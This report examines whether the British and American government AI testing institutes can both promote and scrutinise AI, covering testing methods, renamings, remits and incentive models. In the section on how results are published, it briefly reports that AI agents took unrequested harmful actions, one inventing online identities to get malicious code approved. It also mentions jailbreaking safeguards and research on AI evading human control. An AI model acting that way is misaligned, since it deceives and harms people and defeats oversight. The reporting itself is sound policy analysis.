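# Promoting and Policing AI in the Same Government Testing Body

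## What government AI testing institutes do, and what promotion and capture mean

A government AI testing institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and the United States set up its own under President Biden. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both parent bodies have a duty to help industry grow, and both governments want AI companies to succeed. This revives an old worry about public bodies with two jobs, that people who promote an industry may not report plainly on what is wrong with its products.

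Both institutes have changed their names. The British body was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and has been the AI Security Institute since, so the abbreviation "UK AISI" works for both names. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In this report, "the American centre" refers to the body under all three names.

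### How a test runs

UK AISI does not have the staff to test every model. It says it picks models by estimated risk, using the computing power spent on training and how widely people are expected to have access as rough guides (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

It then needs access to the model, ideally before the public gets it (pre-deployment access). In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post that predates the 2025 renaming, staff asked developers for both the version the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They also wanted to be able to switch off the surrounding safeguards and train the model further themselves. They asked for this because a refusal hides what a model can do, and a criminal who gets past the refusal can use the model's full capability. NIST's *CAISI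 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release of May 2026, notes that developers also frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the American centre.

The institutes use several kinds of test. The cheapest are automated question sets, which a second AI model marks against a rubric written by human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. Uplift studies, which are slow and expensive, compare people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. UK AISI planned to run these tests in stages. A light automated pass would take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results would trigger a further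 week or two of hand-built attacks, and a large jump in capability could justify several weeks of full red-teaming.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, because the same process could make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the answers right, and the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Safeguards also looked weak in British tests. In work around the 2023 Bletchley summit, UK AISI and its partner Faculty AI broke some models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

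The American centre and the UK's AI Security Institute both cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre concentrates on these "demonstrable risks". The UK institute also lists research on whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, whether they could evade human control, and how they might influence people's views.

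Results go first to the developer, ideally in time for it to strengthen safeguards before launch. They also go to government. In Washington, they go through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the American centre convenes and which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The public is told last and receives the least information. UK AISI said from the beginning that it would publish only a selection of its results, and it keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Published findings can be uncomfortable for named companies. In August 2026, as The Indian Express reported, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken harmful actions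 that nobody had asked for, and that one had invented online identities to get malicious code approved.

Neither body issues certificates. UK AISI has always declined to designate any model "safe", saying the science is too young to justify it.

A tester could go easy on a company at many points in this procedure. Someone decides which model to examine, which risks to look for, how hard to push, how to word the finding and whether to publish it. Outsiders see very little of this. UK AISI's staff seem to have understood the problem early, since they wrote that outside evaluators draw legitimacy from their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", including in the choice of risks. They approve the experiments and a draft of the report before the model arrives, mainly to save time and maintain quality, but fixing the report's form in advance may also leave testers less room to soften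 it later.

### Voluntary access and no veto

Neither institute can block or delay a release. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British founding paper, states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026) reports that it still does not approve or ban models. The American centre is part of an agency that IEEE's *NIST* describes as non-regulatory, and it tests under what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls voluntary agreements with the major developers.

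President Trump kept to this pattern in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A clause rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The American centre has no role in that decision, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expect the assessments to build on its existing work. Ropes & Gray (2026), also a law firm, call the scheme voluntary in form but stress how much institutional machinery it creates. A company that sells to the government may well feel less free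 to refuse than the text implies.

Governments do have some power over releases. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The testing centre had no such authority of its own.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised before the Bletchley summit to give UK AISI early access to their models. These promises did not guarantee access. UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release in September 2026. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing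 Politico. The British government announced in October that it had secured access to the latest generation. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that when asked whether this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A tester without legal powers therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests and, in the British case, of a foreign government.

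### What the parent departments are for

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, describes DSIT's purpose as "to drive economic growth", make government more productive and empower citizens. DSIT's first priority is to "accelerate innovation, investment and productivity", and its second is to ensure that people develop and deploy technologies safely. UK AISI is a small part of the department. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, less than 0.5% of the £14.2 billion that DSIT spent in 2024–25.

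In the United States, NIST's mission is "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through better measurement, technical standards and new technology. NIST wrote in Quality Digest that new employees are often surprised to find their laboratory inside the Department of Commerce, and it cited this mission as the explanation.

UK AISI's stated job is to inform governments about risk, while the department above it has the duty to pursue growth. This separation is not complete, since the 2023 founding paper said safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The American centre, by contrast, has promotional duties of its own. NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government, and its tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards.

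### Promotion, scrutiny and capture

A promotion mandate is a duty, in law or ministerial instruction, to help an industry grow, compete or win markets. Scrutiny means finding and reporting what is wrong with an industry's products, whether or not the body has the power to act on its findings. A body with both duties has a dual mandate. The classic case is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until the mid-1970s.

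An agency can hold two roles without having a dual mandate in this sense. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a "covered" model and decide which models cross it. She argues that this leaves no outsider able to catch a mistake. The criticism is fair, but it would apply equally to an agency with no interest in helping AI companies.

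Regulatory capture is a public body's steady shift from the public interest towards the interests of the industry it oversees, caused by that industry's influence. The term fits loosely here because neither institute regulates, but a testing body could be captured in the same way. Both institutes need the companies' models, and most of the relevant expertise is in the companies. UK AISI's vice-chair once led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. These ties could lead to capture, but they are not evidence that it has occurred, since any competent testing body would be expected to have them.

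Anyone can check whether a body has a dual mandate, because the mandate is written down, but capture is a pattern of behaviour that outsiders have to infer. A body with a promotion mandate may resist industry's influence for decades, and a body whose only job is scrutiny may give way to it.

Political control and a lack of money and staff can both look like capture from outside. Political control is direction by elected leaders or their appointees, who may favour the industry, harm it or have other aims. For example, the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers, which AI companies had no obvious reason to want.

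The American centre in late 2026 shows how hard it is to separate capture from political control or a lack of money and stable leadership. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that officials would mute findings in deference to the technology industry, which would be capture or something close to it. Two former officials told her anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which suggests political control. The centre also had only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more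 money and support, which doesn't fit well with the idea that industry simply wants the tester quiet, though a company might also like a well-funded tester that it gets on with.

All three causes would produce the same missing report, and so might ordinary confidentiality, since some findings would help an attacker. The pattern over time could help tell them apart. A tester that is short of staff should fall behind on everything, so a staff shortage would be a poor explanation if it stopped reporting on American models but continued reporting on Chinese ones. Political control should shift when the leadership or its aims change, and will sometimes hurt the companies. Capture should favour the companies fairly consistently and outlast a change of government. None of these signs is conclusive, and an institute two or three years old does not yet have much of a record to judge. The cause still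 matters because the remedies differ. For example, moving a tester out of a growth department does not increase its budget or stop a president from dismissing its director.

Some would put promotion and scrutiny in separate organisations with separate heads, because staff who are responsible for an industry's success will tend to be lenient about its faults. Others would keep them together, because developers share more with a body that wants the technology to succeed, and ministers are more likely to listen to it. A third group thinks the question matters little for a tester that cannot enforce anything, because it has little power for promotion to corrupt.

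## What the British and American institutes were told to do before and after 2025

Each institute's written instructions determine whether it has a mandate to promote AI. In 2025, both institutes received new instructions and new names that dropped the word "safety". The British and American instructions differ from each other more than the names do.

### The founding remits

The British institute began with a broad brief. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalls that Rishi Sunak's government wanted it to study security risks, such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control over a superintelligent system. It was also meant to study harms to society, including misinformation, manipulation of public opinion, and biased systems in transport or the emergency services. The institute invited grant applications on these social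 harms. The 2023 founding paper expressed hope for wider adoption of AI but did not make this part of the institute's job.

The American institute also dates from November 2023 and grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI. Its mission, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, was to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that it was to publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and others together in a consortium on responsible development. According to NIST, before its first renaming the institute had published draft guidelines and had tested models jointly with the British institute before their release. President Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025,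 but the institute continued under its old name for more than four months.

### The British change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. He explained the change in a speech and a press release that day. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name was closer to what most people would expect such an institute to do. He argued that its staff were scientists studying the most serious risks, and that deciding what counts as bias was not their job.

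The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release, also announced work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. These partnerships may not all have been new. Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that the institute would "continue" to work with partners across government, and described its collaboration with the defence laboratory in the present tense.

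Kyle also explicitly told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", which widened the range of models it would examine. He said in Munich that Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

The institute lost bias and freedom of speech as subjects. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. Neither is an obvious substitute for a team with early access to the most advanced models, and Kyle's letter did not show that anyone would test those models for bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, had already told Meyer that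 the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a dropped subject. Ministers also described the change inconsistently. In the press release, they said that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles of British AI policy "from today", but in the written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), they said that these would "continue" to guide policy and that the team had always had the same priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's promise seems fair for the testing of dangerous capabilities, which was the institute's core work before and after the renaming. It does not hold for bias, on which the institute had recently been inviting grant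 applications.

Journalists disagreed about whether the role had grown or shrunk. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role, because the institute would now look at fraud and child abuse material as well as the most extreme dangers. Meyer described a narrower one, in which the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control. The press release does not mention loss of control, which may explain his impression, but Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". In his letter he repeated the warning that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute also kept some of the social side of its old remit, since it still lists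 research on how AI might influence people's views.

The government gave growth as one of its reasons for the change and mentioned it in the title of the press release. Kyle argued that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it, so understanding and reducing the risks helps the whole economy adopt it. Ministers predicted that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and increase its use. Kyle also assured his audience in Munich that the institute's testing was not a barrier to market access or innovation.

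A testing body can raise confidence in AI by finding faults that developers then fix, or by keeping quiet about faults that they don't fix. Kyle gave no sign of wanting the institute to keep quiet. In the same speech, he told a security conference that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, though this could discourage people from using AI. But an institute whose minister expects it to increase the use of AI may still find some results less welcome than others.

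The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The government and the company would look for uses of AI in public services and scientific research, and ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading developers. Meyer reported that neither side mentioned financial terms. The government's new Sovereign AI unit made the agreement, while the institute's own dealings with Anthropic continued to concern research and evaluation. Different teams therefore handled the commercial relationship and the testing. However, the government announced the partnership on the day it relaunched the institute, and presented both as parts of the same plan for growth.

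Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, responded that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but worried that superficial checks, done in the name of security, would clear these systems before they were ready. She did not mention the Anthropic agreement, but it is the kind of partnership she wanted testers insulated from.

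### The American change of June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The renamed centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while making sure these systems met national security standards.

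Paulo Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day, because Lutnick wanted the centre to uphold national security standards without letting standards limit anyone. Lutnick's complaint is also puzzling because the old institute worked through voluntary agreements and had no power to limit innovators.

As industry's main contact in government, the centre was to help with both "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. The old institute had already been a primary contact for industry, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. He then listed six tasks:

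- **Guidelines and standards.** The centre writes guidance on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
- **National security testing.** It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This wording fits poorly with dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, although he did not rule them out.
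- **International comparison.** It assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- **Faults in adversaries' systems.** It looks for security flaws, malign foreign influence, and backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider take control or trigger harmful behaviour.
- **Coordination.** It develops and runs tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.
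- **American interests abroad.** It opposes burdensome foreign regulation and works with other NIST staff on American dominance of AI standards.

Lutnick promised in his introduction to identify vulnerabilities in American as well as foreign systems, and the national security tests cover American models. The centre may therefore find fault with American products, but the detailed list of things to look for, including backdoors and covert behaviour, applies only to foreign ones.

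Opposing foreign regulation is the task that conflicts most directly with testing. If the centre found a serious weakness in an American model and a foreign government proposed a rule to deal with it, the same small office could have to report the weakness accurately and argue abroad that the rule was unnecessary. Its staff might do both honestly, since a real danger can still lead to a bad rule, but a clear published finding would make the rule harder to oppose.

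Early reactions depended on whether people looked at the body's testing work or its purpose. FedScoop judged that its primary role was "more or less the same", because evaluations, voluntary agreements and guidance all continued. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission" and said that the remaining challenge was to give it enough resources and authority. But Investing News Network called the change a sharp departure from Biden's approach. In a second article, in July, Carvao described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

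These readings are compatible. Carson and FedScoop were right that the centre kept its testing tasks, and Carvao was right that Lutnick had changed their purpose. For a study of promotion and scrutiny, the new duties matter more than the tasks that stayed, because nobody had reported that the old institute had a duty to fight foreign regulation.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Despite the plan's title, the centre's tasks listed in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, are mostly technical.

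The plan gave the centre the lead role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the list. It also recommended that the centre and two research funders prioritise three fields: interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally), robustness against attack, and AI control (keeping systems under human control). This brought back a subject that was not on Lutnick's list. Other tasks included helping to build a national network of AI evaluators, collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects, and recruiting leading researchers.

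Some of the work is neither promotion nor scrutiny in the sense used here. For example, under the plan, the centre was to help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, strengthen the government's response to AI incidents, and write security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work.

The plan came closest to Britain's decision on bias when it told NIST, the centre's parent, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. The centre kept some work on slanted output, however. In December 2025 NIST listed "foreign political bias" among the things it would measure in models. The list also included studies of how much AI raises productivity, which could be useful to companies that sell AI.

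When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had also renegotiated earlier partnerships with developers to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. The companies that submit models for testing have therefore agreed to terms based on a remit that includes promoting their industry. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register, did not name the centre but gave the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST's director.

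### The second American renaming

The second renaming followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In it, he told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, websites and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The Pentagon renamed its own AI office in November under the same policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which gives the order's number as 14434.

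The exact day the centre changed its name is less certain, but it was probably in the two weeks after the order. NIST had retitled its general AI page, now *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the centre's new name on 12 October.

The order explains only part of the new name. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text, which does not mention the centre. Officials could have followed the order by changing only "AI" to "SI", but they also added "Advancing" and moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards", so the name now begins with a promotional aim. It is not clear who chose this wording or why.

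Hindustan Times describes the change of terminology as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. Trump wrote in the order that "super intelligence" better captured the technology's "promise" and potential. He kept the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

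The centre's tasks hardly changed. NIST still lists the six tasks that Lutnick set out in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the centre now works on standards with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. This edit may predate the renaming and does not change the balance between promotion and scrutiny.

The centre still appears to be part of NIST, although the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". NIST refers to "NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation" in a recent announcement, and the centre's pages remain on NIST's website. The Associated Press itself reports that the head of the centre's "parent institute" is also its acting director, so the centre is hardly independent of NIST. The acting director, Arvind Raman, took over after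 Chris Fall resigned, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In October the White House was reportedly planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to White House staff, which would change who directs them without necessarily moving the centre out of NIST.

### Whether both countries did the same thing

Meyer saw the British change as part of a strategy of aligning with the Trump administration. The timing gives this some support, since both governments had just refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But Kyle acted almost four months before Lutnick changed the American institute's remit, so he could not have copied that change.

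The table below compares the main tasks before and after the 2025 changes. The last column classifies each task by what it requires staff to do, not by the reasons ministers gave for it.

| Institute | Task | Founding remit | New remit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Test models for chemical, biological and cyber dangers | Yes | Yes | Scrutiny |
| UK | Study the loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Scrutiny |
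| UK | Study bias | Yes, as a smaller part | No | Scrutiny |
| UK | Research criminal uses with the Home Office | No dedicated team | Yes | Scrutiny |
| UK | Lead on testing models from any country | No specific instruction | Yes | Scrutiny |
| US | Test models under voluntary agreements | Yes, for safety and trust | Yes, for national security | Scrutiny |
| US | Coordinate testing across government | Yes | Yes | Scrutiny |
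| US | Write guidelines and help with voluntary standards | Yes | Yes, with a focus on security | Both |
| US | Act as industry's main contact | Yes | Yes | Both |
| US | Compare American and adversary systems | Not reported | Yes | Both |
| US | Find faults in adversaries' systems | Not reported | Yes | Scrutiny |
| US | Research interpretability, control and robustness | Not reported | Yes, from the Action Plan | Scrutiny |
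| US | Enhance American innovation | Not reported | Yes, in Lutnick's statement | Promotion |
| US | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation | Not reported | Yes | Promotion |
| US | Secure American dominance of standards | Not reported | Yes | Promotion |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Finding a backdoor in a Chinese model is scrutiny by any definition, but it also helps the American companies that compete with the model's developer. Voluntary standards can make products both safer and easier to sell. The old American institute already did some of this mixed work, so it was never purely a tester. Even if every doubtful row counted as scrutiny, three of the American tasks would still be about helping an industry win.

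The published British texts contain no instruction for the institute's staff to increase sales, attract investment or represent British companies, although Kyle and his colleagues said that its work would support growth. The only thing Kyle said he had "instructed" the institute to do was to test more models. The press release comes closest to a promotion mandate where ministers predict that the institute will increase the uptake of AI. That is a hope about the effects of testing, and the institute could meet all of its stated duties even if uptake did not rise. Ministers can also give private instructions, so the published remit may not include everything they ask for.

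Britain also gave its deals with AI companies to a separate unit. The United States has separate promotional offices too. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* describes one that the Commerce Department opened in San Francisco in March 2026 to promote exports of American AI. That office now also connects AI companies with customers in federal agencies. The department could have moved the centre's promotional tasks there, but they remain on NIST's list.

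Both governments emphasised security and cut back work on social harms, but only the American one gave its testing body promotional duties. According to the published texts, the American centre must both scrutinise and promote AI. The British institute's duty is scrutiny, but it sits in a department that also promotes AI, and it answers to the minister responsible for both.

This difference may not last. Kyle changed the British remit by announcement, and Lutnick changed the American one the same way. Their successors could probably add a promotional task to the British remit, or remove one from the American list, just as easily. The House committee's briefing mentions a 2024 bill that would have authorised a similar American centre in law, but only as one that the committee had passed.

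## The case for separating promotion from scrutiny

A supporter of separation can expect promotion to crowd out scrutiny even if a testing institute's staff are honest and conscientious, because superiors can more easily see and reward work that promotes AI. Most of the theory comes from economists writing about other kinds of organisation, and some of it fits an AI tester better than the rest.

### Effort moves towards visible results

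Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute about paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardised exams measure badly. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure each only imperfectly. Rewarding one task makes the worker put more effort into it and less into the others.

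Suppose there are two tasks and the employer cannot measure the second at all. Whether the employer should reward the first task depends on whether this expression is positive:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome extra time on one task becomes for the worker as they spend more time on the other. C₂₂ is how quickly extra time on the second task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the employer should offer no reward for the measured task and pay a flat salary instead. This assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, which seems reasonable for scientists who chose to work in government.

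The model can apply to government testers even though most of them already have flat salaries. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), a law review article on agencies with several goals, points out that politicians have ways other than pay to reward and punish. Congress can cut an agency's budget, narrow its jurisdiction or call its head to an unpleasant hearing, and a president can remove appointees. These tools are blunter than a sales commission, but an agency's head has good reason to care about them.

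Biber concludes that agencies will do too little of any work that is hard to measure and gets in the way of work that is easy to measure. He expects this even without regulatory capture. It can happen even if staff want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress cannot be sure they do and has to judge them by results it can see.

Promotion tends to produce results that a minister can see, such as a signed partnership or a rise in the use of AI, while good scrutiny often produces nothing visible. For example, a developer may fix a weakness before launch, and the public never hears about it. But some goals of promotion, such as American dominance of technical standards, are hard to measure, and anyone can count completed evaluations. The thoroughness of those evaluations is much harder to judge, so even a body with no promotional duties could drift towards running many shallow tests.

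### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. An office has 100 staff-days to divide between promotion (p) and scrutiny (s). The output of each task is the square root of the days spent on it, so each extra day adds less than the one before. Superiors reward the office by a√p + b√s, where a and b are the weights they put on promotion and scrutiny.

The office's total reward is highest when one more day on either task would add the same amount, so a/(2√p) = b/(2√s). Rearranging gives p/s = a²/b², so a threefold difference in reward produces a ninefold difference in time.

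| Arrangement | Days on promotion | Days on scrutiny | Promotion output | Scrutiny output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office, equal rewards | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| One office, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Separate scrutiny body with 10 days | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Separate scrutiny body with 25 days | 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Separate scrutiny body with 50 days | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

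If the public values both tasks equally, the unequal rewards reduce total output by about 11%. Scrutiny output alone falls by more than half, so anyone who thinks scrutiny of dangerous models matters more than promotion should count the loss as larger. Someone who thinks promotion is worth three times as much as scrutiny should regard the 90–10 split as ideal.

Separation alone achieves nothing in this example, because a new scrutiny body with 10 days produces exactly what the old office did. It restores the balance only if the new body gets the full 50 days. Separation therefore moves the decision from the head of the office to whoever sets the two budgets, and that person may also prefer promotion. The advantage is that outsiders can easily notice a small budget for a separate body, whereas the head of a joint office can move staff between tasks without telling anyone.

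Equal rewards would also restore the balance without any reorganisation, but superiors cannot easily reward work they cannot see. This is one reason Holmstrom and Milgrom also looked at how an employer should divide tasks into jobs. In their model, an employer shares many small tasks between two workers. The employer does best by giving each task to only one worker, grouping the hardest-to-measure tasks in one job with weaker rewards and the easy-to-measure tasks in the other with stronger rewards. This holds even if the two workers are identical.

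For a testing institute, this result supports giving scrutiny to people whose careers do not depend on promoting AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely employers can group tasks, because some tasks cannot be separated. The result also concerns jobs rather than organisations, so internal separation, with separate staff and reporting lines inside one body, might be enough. The argument for structural separation, with different organisations under different heads, is that a shared head would still control both teams' budgets and staff promotions.

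### Choosing models, risks and staff

A testing institute has to choose which models to spend staff time on. For the American centre, reporting that a Chinese model is insecure serves both scrutiny and the promotion of American AI, while spending two weeks breaking the safeguards of a leading American model serves only scrutiny and may annoy a company that the government is courting. An office with both duties would therefore tend to choose the Chinese model more often, without anyone telling it to.

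It is less clear that a promotion mandate distorts the choice of which risks to study. An automated set of cybersecurity questions gives a score within days, while a study of whether a model could evade human control may take months and end without a clear answer. Rewards for visible results would favour the question set, but they would also do so in a body that only tests. A promotion mandate adds most to the problem when one risk is more embarrassing to industry than another.

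Appointments affect these choices for years. Biber argues that agencies often don't find better ways to measure the work they neglect, even though doing so could in principle correct their bias. One reason is that they recruit people who believe in the main goal. For example, the US Forest Service hired mostly professional foresters, whose training centred on timber, and it was slow to develop information on its other goals.

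A testing institute that is also industry's main contact in government has a good reason to choose a director whom companies like, and that director will hire other staff. An institute that only scrutinized AI could give more weight to a candidate's willingness to publish unwelcome results. Separation would remove the pressure that comes from promotional duties, but the institute would still recruit from AI companies, and some of its staff would hope to work for those companies later.

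### Why one office may not argue both sides well

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why institutions such as courts rely on opposing advocates instead of one neutral investigator. The explanation applies when nobody can observe how hard an investigator searches, so rewards depend on the resulting decisions. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision-maker with no clear reason to change anything, so the result looks much the same as if the investigator had found nothing.

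Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search on either side has a 30% chance of finding strong evidence, and that the investigator earns a reward only if the evidence changes the decision. Searching one side gives a 30% chance of a reward. Searching both sides gives a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the investigator is rewarded only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points, though it takes as much work as the first. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing.

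Each side could instead have its own advocate, who earns a reward when that side wins. If both search, each has a 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, chance of winning. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance. Searching raises each advocate's chance of a reward by 21 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a single investigator's second search, so the decision-maker is more likely to hear both sides.

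This matters most in how a testing institute words its findings. Suppose a new model is excellent at defending computer networks but also helps criminals attack them. An office with both duties might write that the model has "impressive capabilities and some areas for improvement", which would let a minister do whatever he had already planned. A separate tester could state exactly which attacks the model helped with, and a promotion office could set out the benefits, giving the minister two clear accounts to compare.

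Advocates also have reasons to hide evidence against their own side. A body whose only duty is scrutiny might exaggerate dangers, since its importance and budget depend on them. Separation works only if someone else can supply the evidence each advocate leaves out and the decision-maker listens to both advocates.

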